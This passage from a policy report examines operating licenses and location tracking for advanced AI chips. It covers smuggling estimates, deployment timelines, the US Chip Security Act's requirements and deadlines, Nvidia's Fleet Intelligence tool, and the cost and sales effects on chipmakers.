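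These incentives work only on owners who want something from the chipmaker or the US government. A smuggler can't claim on a warranty without revealing where the chip is, and a company that already buys through shell companies has no export approval to lose. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, according to Fernholz in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. If they were as fast as the chips in the earlier example, 5% of them could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days.

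Petrie and Aarne discuss adding hardware to chips after manufacture, which would be quicker than redesigning them and depend less on the chip's designer. A technician might plug a monitoring processor into a spare slot in the server, or replace the component that connects the chip to the network. They think this could be especially useful for countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips. But an attacker could detach an added part more easily than a built-in one, and an owner who refuses a firmware update is unlikely to let a technician in.

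### How long each stage would take

In 2024, Petrie thought firmware licensing could reach new and existing chips within a year. He thought sturdier hardware would take two to four years, citing CNAS, which had estimated 18 months to four years. Petrie and Aarne later estimated how long redesigned chips would take to replace older ones in training the most advanced models. The table shows what these estimates would mean if manufacturers began work in January 2027.

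| Stage | Estimate | Date if work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licenses | About a year | January 2028 |
| First chips with hardened hardware | 18 months to 4 years | July 2028 to January 2031 |
| Redesigned chips displace older ones | 3.7 to 7.9 years | September 2030 to late 2034 |

The last estimate is the sum of two periods. Petrie and Aarne guess that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They then use an Epoch AI analysis, which suggests that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor goes on sale:

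shortest: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

longest: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The first period is less certain because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that Nvidia takes about three years to make a major change, which would make the total 5.7 to 6.9 years.

The second period depends on how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. After three years, the original chips would make up an eighth of the stock if it doubled every year, and 35% if it doubled every two years. Petrie and Aarne accept that slower growth would lengthen their estimate. They doubt that the current pace can last far beyond 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

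Even 7.9 years may be too short for a regulator who wants to enforce a fixed cap. Older chips become slower relative to new ones, but they can still complete the same training run. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, 96% of chips would still work after eight years. The rate may rise as chips age, but ordinary failures won't remove unlicensed chips quickly.

Delay also means that more chips are sold without the license check. Petrie and Aarne wanted their flexHEG hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might keep using them for years afterward. If redesign began in January 2027 and took only a year, the new chips would arrive about halfway through that period. Starting with firmware would let chips leave the factory with the license check sooner, so fewer owners would have to agree to an update. This is the best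 argument for starting with firmware, even though it is weak against a state.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, the main chip-tracking bill in the US Congress, is meant to reveal whether exported chips have ended up somewhere they shouldn't be, such as China. It would not create operating licenses. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

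On December 3, 2026, the Act received the last approval it needed to go into the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, but people familiar with the talks said the Act had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the bill for the Act to become law. Congress probably will, since it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

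In June, the Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) offered a detailed earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the House defense bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that every exported data-center AI chip have a way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted it. Acceptable methods would include regular audits at the buyer's site, statements from a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, and location tracking, in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. The Business Times similarly expects the final Act to call for either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

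It is less clear whether the final text will require anyone to report a missing chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report when a check failed or someone tampered with a chip. In Huizenga's version, the rule "may include" one. In early December, a Reuters explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, still described a duty to notify the government of suspected diversion.

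Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That covers operating licenses, because a license check hinders a chip's functioning on purpose. This is not quite a ban, because the text leaves Commerce's other export-control powers alone, but Commerce couldn't claim that Congress had ordered it to license chips. The Act also wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States.

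The Act could still lead to licenses indirectly. Commerce would have to study stronger protections, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. The earlier comparison of one-time and per-chip attack costs had to rely on assumed figures for this. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* noted that an earlier draft likewise left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study. The table gives the deadlines in Huizenga's version, assuming the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026.

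| What Commerce would have to do | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Propose rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Finish the first study of stronger protections | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger protections, if it chooses to | 2 years after the study | December 2030 |

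Rehman considers these periods far too long and notes that the May 2025 version allowed 180 days, not a year, for the first mechanisms. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Both criticisms seem fair, though Commerce could act before the deadlines and choose its audit dates at random.

Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, though this too is optional. This power is more useful for licensing because a licensing authority would need such a record.

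Representative Foster's plan in May 2025 already included keeping unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as technically harder than tracking them. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, deals only with tracking. According to Infobae, the bill he plans for next year would require each chip to verify its license before connecting. It will depend on the drafting whether this covers chips that never connect to an outside network.

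### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Ahead of the Act, Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that began in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. The Commerce Department will be able to use the tool in its audits, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, CBS News reported.

If a customer removed Fleet Intelligence, the chips would keep running, because it is not a license. Nvidia would then have to notice the missing reports and decide what to do. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

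Its coverage is also limited. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, but Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia alone imported 275,000 in 2024 and 2025. The new requirement applies to cloud companies that specialize in AI, so it might not cover a shell company that bought chips from a reseller.

The requirement shows that a chipmaker can impose conditions on its customers without a law. The same sales contracts could one day require customers to run licensing firmware. Fleet Intelligence could also provide part of the registry that a licensing authority needs, at least for customers who cooperate.

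### A commercial scheme for licensing chip features

Intel took a different approach to getting customers to accept licenses on a chip. In 2023 it introduced Intel On Demand with a new generation of Xeon server processors. Customers could buy a processor with some special-purpose circuits switched off, such as those that speed up encryption and compression, and pay later to turn them on. They then received a signed file for that processor and loaded it through software on the server.

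Intel's mechanism resembles an operating license, but it offers buyers a very different deal. Intel's processors worked without a license, and buying one added to what they could do. An operating license only lets owners keep using a chip they have already paid for. Intel's scheme is therefore weak evidence of whether buyers would accept a chip that stops working without a license.

### Cost, reliability and lost sales

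In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked worldwide before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can prove that a system works worldwide without deploying it that widely. It also says that working prototypes of location checks already run on Nvidia's H100.

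Supporters of operating licenses can't give the second answer, because they have no public prototype. The industry's objection is therefore much stronger against licenses than against tracking. It is a good reason to start with a trial on a few thousand chips whose owners volunteer, but not to reject licenses altogether.

A firmware license adds almost nothing to the cost of making each chip. For more ambitious hardware, Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of 1–2% a significant burden in typical cases. For 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, that is $25 million to $50 million. They put the threshold at 20%, or $500 million, if the hardware had high-level support.

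Lost working time could cost more than the added hardware. Spread over five years, the price of those chips comes to $500 million a year. In the earlier example, with two restarts a month and a two-day round trip, request-and-reply renewal left chips idle 13% of the time. That would waste about $65 million a year, more than the one-time cost of hardware that added 2% to the price of the chips. Numbered licenses with a reserve would avoid most of this loss. The renewal method may therefore matter more to owners than the price of the circuits.

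Chipmakers also fear losing customers to competitors whose chips need no license. Buyers who suspect a hidden kill switch have a reason to buy elsewhere, and a US rule can't bind a foreign company that designs and makes its own chips. Even for tracking, Huizenga's text would have Commerce assess foreign competitors every year and let it waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies. A waiver would protect sales, but it would also exempt more chips just as foreign chips without any check were becoming common.

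Supporters reply that security could increase sales. According to the Senate version of the Act, better-secured chips would allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Huizenga's version would have Commerce recommend such changes. Petrie argues similarly that licenses might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. A regulator can take a greater risk on a buyer if it can later stop renewing that buyer's licenses.

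License checks may not restore Nvidia's sales in China, apparently the largest market at stake. Those sales were worth $17 billion, or 13% of the company's total, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying even Nvidia chips without license checks, and another measure in the defense bill, the AI Overwatch Act, aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If Congress bans those sales outright, adding a license check won't let Nvidia resume them. A state is also the buyer most likely to break the check, so a government that relaxed its controls in exchange for a firmware license would be taking a serious risk.

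The case is better in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips there, because Chinese companies had used data centers in the region to train AI models. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have a material effect on its business. Commerce could instead allow larger shipments to buyers who accepted operating licenses and inspections. Most of those buyers would want to buy again, so they would have a reason to keep the license check intact.
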